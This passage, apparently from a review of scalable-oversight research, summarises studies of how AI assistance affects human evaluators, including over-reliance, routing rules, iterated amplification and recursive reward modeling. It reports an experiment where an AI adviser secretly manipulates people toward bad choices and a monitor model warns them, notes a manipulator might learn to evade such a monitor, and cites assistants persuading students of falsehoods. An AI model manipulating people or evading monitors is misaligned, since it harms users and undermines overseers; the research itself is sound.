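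Later results on MMLU support their prediction that the human contribution shrinks. *ChatBench* (2025) collected people's answers to MMLU questions, both alone and in conversation with a model. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the data from 643 participants. People alone got 61.2 percent right, people with GPT-4o got 85.1 percent, and GPT-4o alone got 88.4 percent. In 2022, people working with a model had scored ten points higher than the model alone. Here they scored three points lower, although the participants and questions weren't the same.

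These participants relied on the model too little. Kong and colleagues estimate that participants gave its evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and that the right amount of trust would have raised their score by about 2.6 points, which still wouldn't have beaten the model. In Kong and colleagues' mathematical analysis, an ideal reasoner with an AI assistant does better than the AI alone unless the AI's evidence already includes everything the person has. This is a more general version of the result that the person's contribution k(1 − a) shrinks to zero.

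Encouragingly, people can still add something when a model is better than they are, at least on some kinds of work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI help with reviewing court cases for default judgment, which a court can enter when a defendant doesn't respond. The AI outperformed unassisted people on every legal requirement they had to check, but people assisted by the AI outperformed it on most requirements and caught most of its mistakes.

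### What a convincing test needs

The model has to be better than the evaluators on the test questions, or the evaluators may succeed just by knowing the answers. Researchers can screen evaluators in advance with separate questions, which is better than removing the best performers afterward. Some of the model's errors should also be plausible and consistent, so that evaluators can't expose them just by finding a contradiction.

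The answer key has to be reliable, which is hard to achieve for difficult work, as *FindTheFlaws* showed with its medical questions. Participants must also not see the key until they finish. Researchers who try 20 forms of help and keep the one that scores best have used the answers to choose it, even if no participant saw them, so they need to test that form of help on a new subject.

A good result also depends on the comparison, and most experiments leave out at least one of these:

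| Compared with | What a better result would show |
|---|---|
| People with the same time and sources but no AI | The help is useful at all |
| Always accepting the model's answer | People add something to the model |
| People who see only the model's answer and reasoning | The form of help matters, beyond access to the answer |
| Experts | The method could replace expert supervision on this task |

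The third comparison, open consultancy, is the hardest to beat. In it, a single model argues for whichever answer it prefers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had outperformed open consultancy with a frontier model as the consultant. An overall score can hide the cases where the model was wrong, so a test should report those separately. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* also requires that assistance make errors easier to detect and preserve the corrections people make.

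The most important thing these experiments leave out is training. The model stayed fixed in all of them, whereas in the cycle the next model trains on the assisted grades. Suppose 99 percent of a model's bad outputs have ordinary flaws, which assisted evaluators catch nine times in ten, and 1 percent have a flaw that they never catch. Before training, the evaluators would catch 89 percent of bad outputs. If each round of training makes the model's bad outputs resemble the ones that evaluators approved in the round before, that figure falls to 82 percent after one round, 45 after two and 8 after three. These numbers are invented and real training is messier, but they show that a high score against a fixed model doesn't guarantee a good training signal.

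A convincing test would therefore train one copy of a model on ordinary grades and another on assisted grades, then have experts score both without knowing which is which. The original sandwiching proposal included training, but the 2022 experiment left it out for simplicity. An easier step would be to train a consultant to convince the judge. Recchia and colleagues suggest this stricter form of open consultancy as a comparison.

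The tasks should also go beyond multiple choice. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) is a step in that direction. In its experiments, a non-expert guides a model that writes the requirements for a software product, and the expert evaluator takes no part in the writing.

Even a good test covers only models whose work some expert can still score. Cotra assumed that a method that works for people at several levels of ability, and in several fields, has a good chance of still working once models surpass the best experts. Researchers can partly check this assumption by repeating the test with stronger models and harder questions. If assisted evaluators fall further behind the experts each time, researchers have little reason to expect the method to work once no expert can score the models' work.

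## Why help can leave fewer errors caught

An evaluator's overall score combines their accuracy when the AI is right and their accuracy when it is wrong. Help can raise the first and lower the second. This is usually a bad trade, because developers pay evaluators to catch the AI's errors. A developer who is happy with the AI's verdicts can use them directly without paying an evaluator.

Complementarity means that people and AI together judge more accurately than either does alone. The main obstacle is over-reliance, when people accept an assistant's wrong answer even though their own judgment would have been right. In the extreme case Shah and colleagues describe, a person who receives an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, leaving little point in involving a person.

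### Measuring what people add

When a person and an AI judge the same item, they can both be right, both be wrong, or split in either direction. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the opportunity, Ω, is the share of items on which only the person is right, and the risk, R, is the share on which only the AI is right. Two more figures split the person's accuracy according to whether the AI is right:

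q₀ = the chance that the person is right when the AI is wrong

q₁ = the chance that the person is right when the AI is right

If the AI is right on a share a of the items, then

person's accuracy = (1 − a)q₀ + aq₁

and the first term is Ω. Someone who could always pick the right answer when either of them had it would score a + Ω. That beats the better of the two by whichever is smaller, Ω or R. Two judges who are each right 65 percent of the time may therefore have a lot to offer each other or nothing at all, depending on whether they fail on the same items.

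### More agreement and fewer corrections

The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. People judged, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item in each of three conditions, and the researchers took their most common answer as the committee's.

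In one condition, people worked alone. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed its three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the third, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. It then combined everything into a final answer for the person to review.

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3 percent of items. Committees without help were right on 62.5 percent of all items, made up of 12.7 percent that Sonnet got wrong and 49.8 percent that it also got right. When people saw Sonnet's candidate answers, committee accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong (q₀) fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent, and accuracy on the items it got right (q₁) rose by 7.3 points. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7 percent of items, so the share of all items on which only the committee was right fell from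 12.7 percent to 0.206 × 34.7, or about 7.1 percent. The same calculation gives the rest of the second column.

| Share of all items (%) | Without help | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| Only the committee right | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| Both wrong | 22.0 | 27.6 |
| Committee's accuracy | 62.5 | 61.7 |

The committees' accuracy barely changed, but the number of Sonnet's errors they could have corrected fell from about 500 to about 280. A perfect way of choosing between the two answers would now reach 72.4 percent accuracy, down from 78.0 percent.

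The subtasks were more misleading because they raised the committees' overall accuracy from 62.5 to 64.5 percent while lowering their accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would adopt this kind of help and lose about two-fifths of the corrections. On detailed but unsafe robot plans, committees gave the right verdict 89.7 percent of the time without help, 81.2 percent with candidate answers, and 84.9 percent with subtasks. Help improved their verdicts on safe plans, so it seems to have made them more willing to approve both safe and unsafe plans.

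Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on one set of questions, drawn from legislation and medical sources, about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. People knew little about this and the models knew a lot, so deferring to the models helped. But on the 58 questions that the researchers held out for testing, committees with candidate answers scored 69.0 percent, while Sonnet alone scored 84.5 percent. Committees with subtasks scored 72.4 percent, the same as Gemini alone. Help made the committees much more accurate on these questions, but it didn't give a developer a reason to use them instead of a model alone.

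The researchers warn that these comparisons are observational. They ran the three conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For the robot plans, only 11 people made all the judgments without help, and 43 made those with subtasks. The assistants were also at a disadvantage on two sets of factual questions, because they had no web search and the models they stood in for did. On one of these sets, candidate answers lowered committees' accuracy by 26.3 points, probably more because the advice was bad than because of how people used it.

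Data processing errors can also create a false benefit. On questions about cultural knowledge, the software at first discarded 25.8 percent of the answers from people working alone because the answers weren't in the expected format. It discarded almost none from people with subtasks, whose screen forced the right format. This error accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on those questions before the researchers fixed it.

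The loss of corrections is harder to explain away because it appeared with both kinds of help and held for individual raters when the researchers weighted the eight sets equally. With that weighting, accuracy on the AI's errors fell by 12.6 points for candidate answers and 10.8 for subtasks. Two earlier studies that led to this one found related problems.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* reports fact-checking experiments in which whether the help worked depended on its form. People judged the accuracy of single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, with help from an AI fact-checker. The fact-checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers could show or hide each of these parts.

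The researchers tested nine forms of help, each with a different group of about 72 people, and compared them with a group that had no help. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was right only about 60 percent of the time on these sentences, and people without help were right 69.3 percent of the time. The only form of help that clearly improved on that was showing people the search results and selected quotations, with no reasoning or verdict. People who had this help were right 73.3 percent of the time.

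Splitting the sentences by whether the fact-checker was right shows why. When it was right, the quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. When it was wrong, people scored 64.0 percent with the quotations and 61.5 percent without them, a gain that could be noise. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85 percent when it was right and lowered accuracy significantly when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly canceled out. Showing two opposing write-ups side by side neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because there was so much text that people ignored it.

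A quotation can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A reader who sees only the quotation has to draw their own conclusion, and may draw a better one.

The benefit didn't last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who had more practice by then, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Quotations no longer gave a measurable benefit on the difficult sentences, and a full write-up with a verdict and a confidence score now made people significantly less accurate. Practice had improved these fact-checkers more than any form of help had, and help designed for beginners hindered them once they were experienced.

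### Why people stop correcting the AI

The other earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), covered a wider range of tasks. It used 1,886 questions from nine sources, including hard science exams, long reading passages and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. More than 420 people took part. On the questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, some participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation.

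On the 122 test questions in this group, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7. This is weak evidence of complementarity, because people mostly improved by adopting the model's correct suggestions. They gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right and only 5.3 on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. These figures for people are averages over individuals. By majority vote, their accuracy rose only from 35.2 to 38.5 percent, and they beat the model by one question.

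Xu and colleagues found that participants anchored on the first suggestion, meaning they started from it and didn't move far enough from it. They tended to discount the second suggestion even when it was correct. On tedious questions, they used the suggestions as a shortcut instead of working through the problem.

The later study put the candidates in random order and hid the model's ranking, which should have weakened this kind of anchoring. But when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another candidate was right, people rarely found the right one. Of those who picked a listed answer, 11 percent chose correctly on the set about deceptive messages and 16 percent on the set about chatbot replies. Since they couldn't see the ranking, they probably chose the wrong answer because it came with a more convincing reason.

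In one case, a trading agent bought shares after several insider tips, then told its manager that the tips were among the information behind the decision. The answer key classed this report as not deceptive, and three people working alone all agreed. Three others saw two candidate answers side by side, one based on the claim that the agent had tried to obscure its real reasons and the other on the fact that it had partly disclosed them. All three called the report deceptive, but they were less confident on average than the three who had worked alone.

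Subtasks were supposed to prevent this by giving people the parts of a question that were hard for the model. But on the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the subtasks, and in 86.5 percent of sessions it left none for the person to fill in, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

The choice of subtasks can also push people toward an answer. One item asked which of two replies was better for a user who worried that writing for streaming services had changed the art. Three people working alone chose the first reply, which the user had preferred. Three others saw subtasks in which Gemini had already answered that the second reply validated the user's concern in more detail and was better overall, and all three chose the second. The researchers write that "each step was the model's own preference restated".

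Sometimes the subtasks leave out the question people need to answer. Xu and colleagues also tried subtasks and describe a conversation that people were supposed to check for deception. The model split this task into questions about gardening, the subject of the conversation, and none was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Committees answered nine of the test's 17 deception questions correctly on their own and none with subtasks.

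### Trust that survives repeated errors

People might be expected to stop following an assistant that keeps misleading them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this on university students with questions about physics, probability and logic. In the most demanding of their experiments, which had 420 participants, it went like this:

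1. The student answers 30 questions and rates their confidence in each answer.
2. They discuss four of the questions, one at a time, with an assistant that argues for an answer the researchers have assigned. For some students it is right all four times, and for others it is wrong all four times.
3. After each discussion, the student answers again. Half of the students then learn the correct answer.
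4. In a fifth discussion, the assistant argues against an answer that the student had right. On average, students had been 95 percent confident in this answer.

Some students saw a one-line hint instead of having a discussion. For those who had discussions, the table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer at the end.

| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
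|---|---|---|
| Student learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Student did not | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students learned to distrust the bad assistant. Without it, the assistant's four earlier errors made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38 and 48 percent may be chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, where the last question was one the student had been unsure about, a consistently right assistant persuaded them 90 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 89 percent. Trust started high and fell only when students found out about errors. When asked afterward, students in that experiment rated the bad assistant as wrong more often than the good one, but they had followed it anyway.

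Students were somewhat sensitive to the truth on questions they felt sure about. In the first discussions of the two earlier experiments, which covered such questions, they gave in 84 percent of the time when the assistant argued for the truth and 57 percent of the time when it argued for a falsehood. The difference disappeared on questions they felt unsure about. Evaluators who need an assistant are also unsure, and they usually get no feedback, since a developer who already knew the right answer wouldn't need their grade.

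These assistants had instructions to persuade, so the results are closer to a worst case than to normal use. But an assistant trained on people's approval may learn to persuade without being told to. Much of the harm came from the discussion itself. Students who talked to the assistant switched 42 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for those who saw only the one-line hint.

### Deciding when to use the human answer

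If people stop judging independently when they see the AI's view, a developer could have them answer without seeing it and choose between the two answers afterward. Compared with always using the AI's answer, a rule for choosing gets one more item right whenever it replaces a wrong AI answer with a right human one, and one fewer whenever it replaces a right AI answer with a wrong human one. The simplest rule uses the AI's answer if the AI's confidence is above some threshold and the person's answer otherwise.

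In fact-checking, accuracy rose when human answers replaced the AI's on the sentences where the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 87.7 percent of all the sentences, and committees of people were right on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences with the lowest AI confidence, the committees scored 71.3 percent and the AI 60.5 percent. Those sentences were about 15 percent of the total, so using the committees' answers for them raised the overall score by 1.6 points, from the AI's 87.7 percent to 89.3 percent. When people also saw the quotations, the committees scored 84.5 percent on those sentences and the combined score reached 91.3 percent.

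That is a real case of complementarity in which the AI is better than people overall. The result may look somewhat better than it should, though, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, and the run with quotations was open to people who had already practiced in earlier rounds.

The same idea barely improved accuracy in Xu and colleagues' study. On their 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9 percent and committees scored 49.9 percent. The best rule scored 69.3 percent, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone, or about four questions. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, so there was less to gain. The test was also unlikely to distinguish such a small effect from zero.

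The bigger problem was that the model's confidence didn't indicate which questions those were. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

In the 2026 safety study, combining human and AI answers could have helped more, but the researchers still couldn't achieve that gain. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and source of human answers. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI alone. One rule for Gemini always chose the AI's answer, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

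Low confidence shows that a question is hard for the model, but not that people would do better on it. On cultural questions where Sonnet gave mixed answers over five attempts, people were right in 33 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 17. On a set of reasoning puzzles, Sonnet was right in 17 disagreements and people in 11. Consistent mistakes are worse, because the rule never sends them to a person. On 39 of the unsafe robot plans that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times.

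Other signals did no better. The researchers had a language model read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it, using a list of the kinds of question on which people had done better in Xu and colleagues' work. This method scored 1.1 points below the AI alone, a difference that could be chance, so the patterns from one set of tasks didn't seem to carry over to another. The researchers also trained several methods to read an open model's internal activity or estimate its confidence, but none consistently beat the better of the person and the AI working alone.

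Help and routing can also interfere with each other. People with subtasks reported more confidence than people without them, so a rule that compares confidence chose their answers more often. Even after routing, accuracy on the items that the AI got wrong was 7.2 points lower when individual raters had seen candidate answers. A developer therefore can't give everyone an assistant and rely on a routing rule to fix the errors afterward.

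### An assistant that watches another model

In one setting, an extra model did help people resist an AI that was misleading them. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions while talking to an AI adviser: whom to hire, which folders to open to a coding agent, which strategy to pitch to a board, and where to invest. In two of the four, the adviser secretly tried to steer them to a bad choice, such as a fund with high broker fees. Half of the people also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and privately warned them when it suspected manipulation, but couldn't block anything.

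Adding a warden, an older and weaker model than the manipulative adviser, cut the adviser's success rate from 65.4 percent to 30.4 percent. The effect was smallest for hiring, where the 19-point drop could have been due to chance.

Warnings also made people suspicious of honest advisers, so people with honest advisers made the right decision 8.6 points less often. In the hiring task, for example, the warden often wrongly flagged a normal discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. Whether the warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If a share p of advisers are manipulative and both kinds of bad decision are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm when 35.0p is greater than 8.6(1 − p), or p is above about 20 percent. The study used 50 percent. When manipulation is rare, a warden like this would do more harm than good unless being manipulated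 is much worse than ignoring good advice.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which a language model took the person's place. The manipulator succeeded 34.7 percent of the time with no warden, 13.5 percent with a weak one and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the manipulator. Telling the target to be skeptical worked about as well as some of the wardens, so part of their effect may just be general suspicion. The researchers also found that a single model was a poor stand-in for people's decisions, so the figures for the weak and strong wardens are only suggestive.

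The warden probably helped where candidate answers didn't because people were already inclined to follow the adviser, and a warning against it restored some of their independence. In the other studies, people started with their own judgment, and the assistant pulled them toward the AI's. People could also check whether the warden's claim was fair by looking back at the conversation they had just read. But the manipulator wasn't trained against this warden. A model rewarded for getting past a warden might learn to steer people in ways the warden doesn't flag.

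### Conditions under which help improves checking

These experiments, together with the earlier ones on critiques and sandwiching, suggest four conditions:

1. The assistant supplies evidence that the evaluator can verify.
2. The assistant makes different errors from the model it helps to check.
3. The evaluator judges the work before seeing the assistant's view.
4. The evaluator finds out how accurate their judgments, and the assistant's, have been.

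Evidence that evaluators can verify is the best-supported form of help. It worked in the fact-checking experiment, and a bug report provides it when the evaluator can run the program. Such evidence is often unavailable for conceptual work.

People are more likely than another AI to make different errors from the AI being checked. In the safety study, people working alone corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets, although they were less accurate overall. A perfect choice between Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have scored 74.9 percent on the test items, compared with at least 78.1 percent for a perfect choice between either model's answers and people's. This is a reason not to use copies of one model as both worker and assistant, because a person who defers to the assistant would miss any error that both copies miss.

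Asking people to judge first has less direct support. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites earlier work in which this reduced over-reliance, but none of the three complementarity studies tested it. It can't be enough by itself, because students in the trust experiments committed to an answer before each discussion and many still abandoned that answer. A more dependable benefit is that the developer has a record of the first judgment. If an evaluator changes their mind after seeing the assistant's view, a second person can review the item, so a correct first judgment isn't lost.

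Feedback made the largest difference in the trust experiments, where it cut the success of the always-wrong assistant from 48 to 21 percent. Developers can provide feedback by mixing in items with known answers, such as programs with planted bugs. But this only shows evaluators how reliable the assistant is on work that someone can already check. If it is less reliable on harder work, they will trust it too much there. Students who had learned from feedback that the assistant had been right in every earlier discussion gave up a correct answer most often, 67 percent of the time.

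## Amplification: splitting a hard question into easier ones

The subtasks in those experiments were meant to break a large question into small, manageable ones. Amplification uses the same idea, with models answering the parts of a hard question and a person combining their answers. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned this into a training method called iterated amplification. They intended it for work such as designing a transit system, which a person can't do well enough to demonstrate or understand well enough to grade.

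### How the loop works

Call the person H and the model in training X. One round goes like this:

1. H receives a question and writes a smaller question that would help answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question. H reads the answer and writes the next one, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines what the copies have answered into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains to give H's final answer directly, without seeing the smaller questions.
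5. The next round starts with the improved X.

The first three steps are amplification, because they combine a person and a weaker model into a more capable team. The fourth is distillation, which trains a model to give in one step the answer that a slower system reached in many. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering questions with access to a model M. The whole method is to keep training M to imitate Amp(M).

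At first the model, X, answers at random, so the human, H, gets no help from it and can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X for the easy questions and answer slightly harder ones, and X learns to copy those answers too. The method works as long as H and X together stay slightly better than X alone.

Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, because H would otherwise have to split a huge number of questions by hand. The second model produces most of the training data. H keeps supplying new examples because X's answers change as it learns.

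Amplification can work without anyone knowing the right answer to the hard question. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits the question and weighs the parts, so nothing outside the loop will correct H if the splits are bad.

### Pineapples in Denmark

Leike and colleagues use the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark, and split it into three. This version adds a second level and some invented figures:

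- How many people live in Denmark? (6 million)
- How many pineapples does the average Dane eat in a year?
  - What share of Danes eat pineapple? (half)
  - How many does each of them eat in a year? (4)
- How long does a pineapple stay in storage?
  - How many days does it spend in warehouses and shops? (10)
  - How many days does it spend in a kitchen? (4)

In the first round, the person answers the questions that have figures beside them, and the model learns those answers. In the second round, the person has to say how many pineapples the average Dane eats. They ask the model for the two figures, multiply them and get 2. They also add 10 and 4 to get 14 days of storage. The model learns to answer "2" and "14 days" directly. In the third round, the person asks the model the three main questions and calculates

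6,000,000 × 2 × 14/365 ≈ 460,000

and the model learns to give that answer in one step. In real training there would be a great many questions, so that the model learned how to make such estimates and not just these numbers.

If every question splits into three, the person never handles more than three answers at once, but ten levels of splitting end in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, small questions. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates an "exponentially large team" of copies of the person.

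Mistakes travel up the same way. If pineapples really spend 24 days in warehouses and shops, the final answer is only half what it should be, but the person who calculates it sees "14 days" and has no particular reason to doubt it.

### Composing an answer and grading one

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation. In both methods, earlier models help a person with parts of a problem. In the 2018 version of amplification, the person composes an answer for the new model to copy, whereas in recursive reward modeling the new model produces the answer and the person only has to grade it.

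Suppose the new model makes two attempts at the pineapple question, one by multiplying some guesses and the other by working from import records. The person may never have thought of import records, but if an assistant finds them and explains how to read them, the person can still tell that the second attempt is better and grade it higher. A model trained to copy the person's own answers would have learned the rougher method. Leike and colleagues point out that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source.

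The drawback is that the person sees less of the reasoning. They grade the outcome and can also choose to comment on how the model reached it. Leike and colleagues expected a model that imitates an expert's reasoning step by step to be easier to interpret and trust, though perhaps not economically competitive. Distillation loses some of that advantage anyway. Christiano and colleagues note that the person's way of splitting the problem is only used to produce training data, and the trained model may solve the problem in a completely different way.

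The two proposals are close in practice. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many real applications would learn a reward function from the team and use it to train the model. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano later described RLHF as groundwork for methods like amplification, which also train models on expensive human judgments.

### Puzzles with known answers

The 2018 paper tested the loop on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up after repeating the same shuffle up to 63 times. This question is easy to split, because twelve shuffles are six shuffles done twice, and six are three done twice. The model received correct answers only to the most basic questions, such as where an item goes after one shuffle.

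Models trained with amplification solved all five puzzles. Amplification needed somewhat more training steps than ordinary training on correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question. If real work needed similarly few examples, people could realistically provide them.

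However, a short program written by the researchers split the questions, so no person took part. Christiano and colleagues say these experiments give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. The experiments do show that training can be stable even though the model learns from a team made up largely of its own copies.

Early language models also benefited from splitting, but they lost accuracy with every level. EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems, in which one wrong step was enough to make the final answer wrong. With one level of nesting, the model got 66 percent right when it worked step by step and 15 percent when it answered directly. With three levels, it got 17 percent and 2 percent.

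### Summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied the idea to a task that people do care about. The OpenAI team wanted a model to summarize novels of more than 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could only take in about 1,500 words at once. A program cut each book into about 200 sections. The model summarized each section, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Its input also included summaries of earlier parts of the book for context.

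People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries to train a reward model. To compare two summaries of a whole book, a person read only the summaries one level down instead of the book. The researchers estimated that each judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much without those lower-level summaries. They regarded the method as a form of both amplification and recursive reward modeling, since the lower-level summaries help the model write the next summary and help a person grade it.

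The final test used 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had never seen, with two people paid to read each one. These readers gave more than 5 percent of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and more than 15 percent a score of 5. Some human-written summaries got the same scores, but they were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like a list of events.

The result most relevant to the proposed cycle is less encouraging. Wu and colleagues trained one version of their model only on the first small branch of the tree, which consisted of the opening sections of a book and one summary combining them. It did about as well as versions trained on the full tree, and a last round of full-tree training made the largest model noticeably worse. Training on grades from the upper levels, where people relied most on the model's earlier summaries, therefore brought no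 measurable improvement. The researchers suspected that errors from lower levels had built up and that their order of training was poor, but they didn't establish the cause.

Their instructions may also have contributed. Evaluators judged each summary only against the text in front of them, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary could get full marks. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people consult the book when something looked wrong, but this would have complicated the work, and their models couldn't read enough text at once. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so an assistant could now answer an evaluator's questions about any part of it.

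### Judging an argument one step at a time

The research organization Ought studied factored cognition, the idea that people can solve complex thinking tasks by splitting them into small tasks that each make sense alone. Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument if each of them saw only one step:

1. An expert reads a film review by Roger Ebert and writes a claim about it that is almost certainly true or almost certainly false.
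2. The expert argues for the claim, true or false, with subclaims and short quotations from the review.
3. Another expert adds quotations that count against it.
4. Each judge sees a single step, such as one subclaim and its quotations, and estimates how likely it is to hold. At least four people judge every step.
5. The system accepts the claim only if every step passes.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69 percent of the time. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 percent. But Ought chose the passing mark and the way of combining judges' estimates after seeing the results, and two other settings scored 59 and 55 percent. The experiment is some evidence that people can spot a bad step without seeing the rest of an argument, but it is little evidence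 of how reliably they can do it.

### Small choices about a large plan

The recent paper *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* describes a system that uses a tree to find out what a user wants. Someone who asks for a recipe-sharing website probably can't write a professional specification for it, but can choose between options for one feature. The system divides the specification into topics and asks the user to pick or rank options for each. Users can also answer that they don't know or don't care. After every topic, the system adjusts the remaining questions based on the answers so far.

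A target document described what the user wanted, and the researchers scored each specification by the share of the document's requirements it met. They compared the tree with a free-form conversation and with coding tools that asked no questions.

| Model | No questions | Free-form conversation | Tree of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
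| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54 percent is the difference between the last two columns for Gemini. But Gemini did worse after a conversation than with no questions, and the tree improved on using no questions by only 19 percent. The tree's improvement over no questions was less than 4 percent for Claude and 39 percent for GPT-5.

In all 37 test cases, a language model played the user and had the target document to guide its answers, whereas real users often don't know what they want until they see it. One real person worked through ten cases, and the scores again rose as the person answered more questions. According to an AI judge, the websites that a model built from the specifications met 66 percent of the requirements instead of 34. The user's choices only settle what the software should do, so someone still has to check that the finished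 code does it.

### When every part passes and the whole is wrong

Leike and colleagues require the split to cover every aspect of the work. If nobody assesses some aspect, training may push it in any direction, including a harmful one. Developers could have a second agent look for gaps, and could also use real-world results to learn which lists of checks were incomplete. The gardening subtasks that failed to help people detect deception had this kind of gap.

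Even when a person splits a question into a complete list of parts, they can miss a problem in how the parts fit together. Suppose a planned transit system would cost $300,000 a day to run and needs 100,000 daily riders. One copy of a model checks whether that many people would ride, and finds that they would at a $2 fare. Another checks whether 100,000 riders could cover the cost, and finds that they could at a $4 fare. Both answers are right, but the plan loses $100,000 a day at either fare. At $2 the riders bring in only $200,000, and at $4 half of them stay home, which also leaves $200,000. The person could easily ask whether the two answers assume the same fare, but they have to think of asking, and the answers they receive may not mention fares.

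In one case from Ought's experiment, an expert argued that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading. The judges accepted the argument. In fact the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims showed otherwise. The second expert couldn't point out this gap, because the rules allowed only quotations and a quotation can't show that evidence is missing. At one setting, the judges accepted nine false claims, and Ought found that they had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them.

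The book summaries failed in similar ways. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance. The model saw only a short section of the chapter and wrote that someone had asked for "her hand in marriage". An evaluator who saw the same section could easily have approved the summary. Wu and colleagues also describe a love or resentment that builds through small details across a whole book. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so every chapter summary can be good while the summary of the book misses its main theme.

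### Whether some understanding can't be split

A skeptic can argue that such cases are typical of hard work. On a complicated engineering project, the best way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change the software, and only someone who understands both will think of it. The engineers spend much of their time explaining things to one another so that their knowledge overlaps. Replacing ten of them with a hundred who each have a tenth of the time would probably ruin the project.

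*Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment from 2018 that came close to testing this. Programmers worked on a problem for ten minutes each, then handed their notes and code to someone who had never seen it. They solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant sometimes inherited a ten-page document and needed the whole ten minutes to read it. The same participant made the most progress when the task in the notes was self-contained, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. An organizer thought the experiment showed little, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the difficulty.

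Christiano and colleagues respond to the complaint that splitting wastes effort by arguing that it doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model do 10 percent better together than one does alone, the model can learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, and they don't have the office politics of a human team. This is a good answer, but it assumes that splitting helps at least slightly, and subtasks have sometimes made people worse at catching an AI's errors.

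Only the training data has to come from split-up work, so the finished model can learn to treat a problem as a whole. But it still learns from the team's answers. If the team never notices the resentment building through a novel, those answers won't teach the model to mention it.

The most promising reply is that when part of the grading can't be split, an assistant can do that part and a person can check its evidence piece by piece. Writing a good novel may take a single mind, and so may noticing its main theme. But an assistant that has read the entire book could name the theme and point to the ten passages that best support it, and a person could read those in a few minutes.

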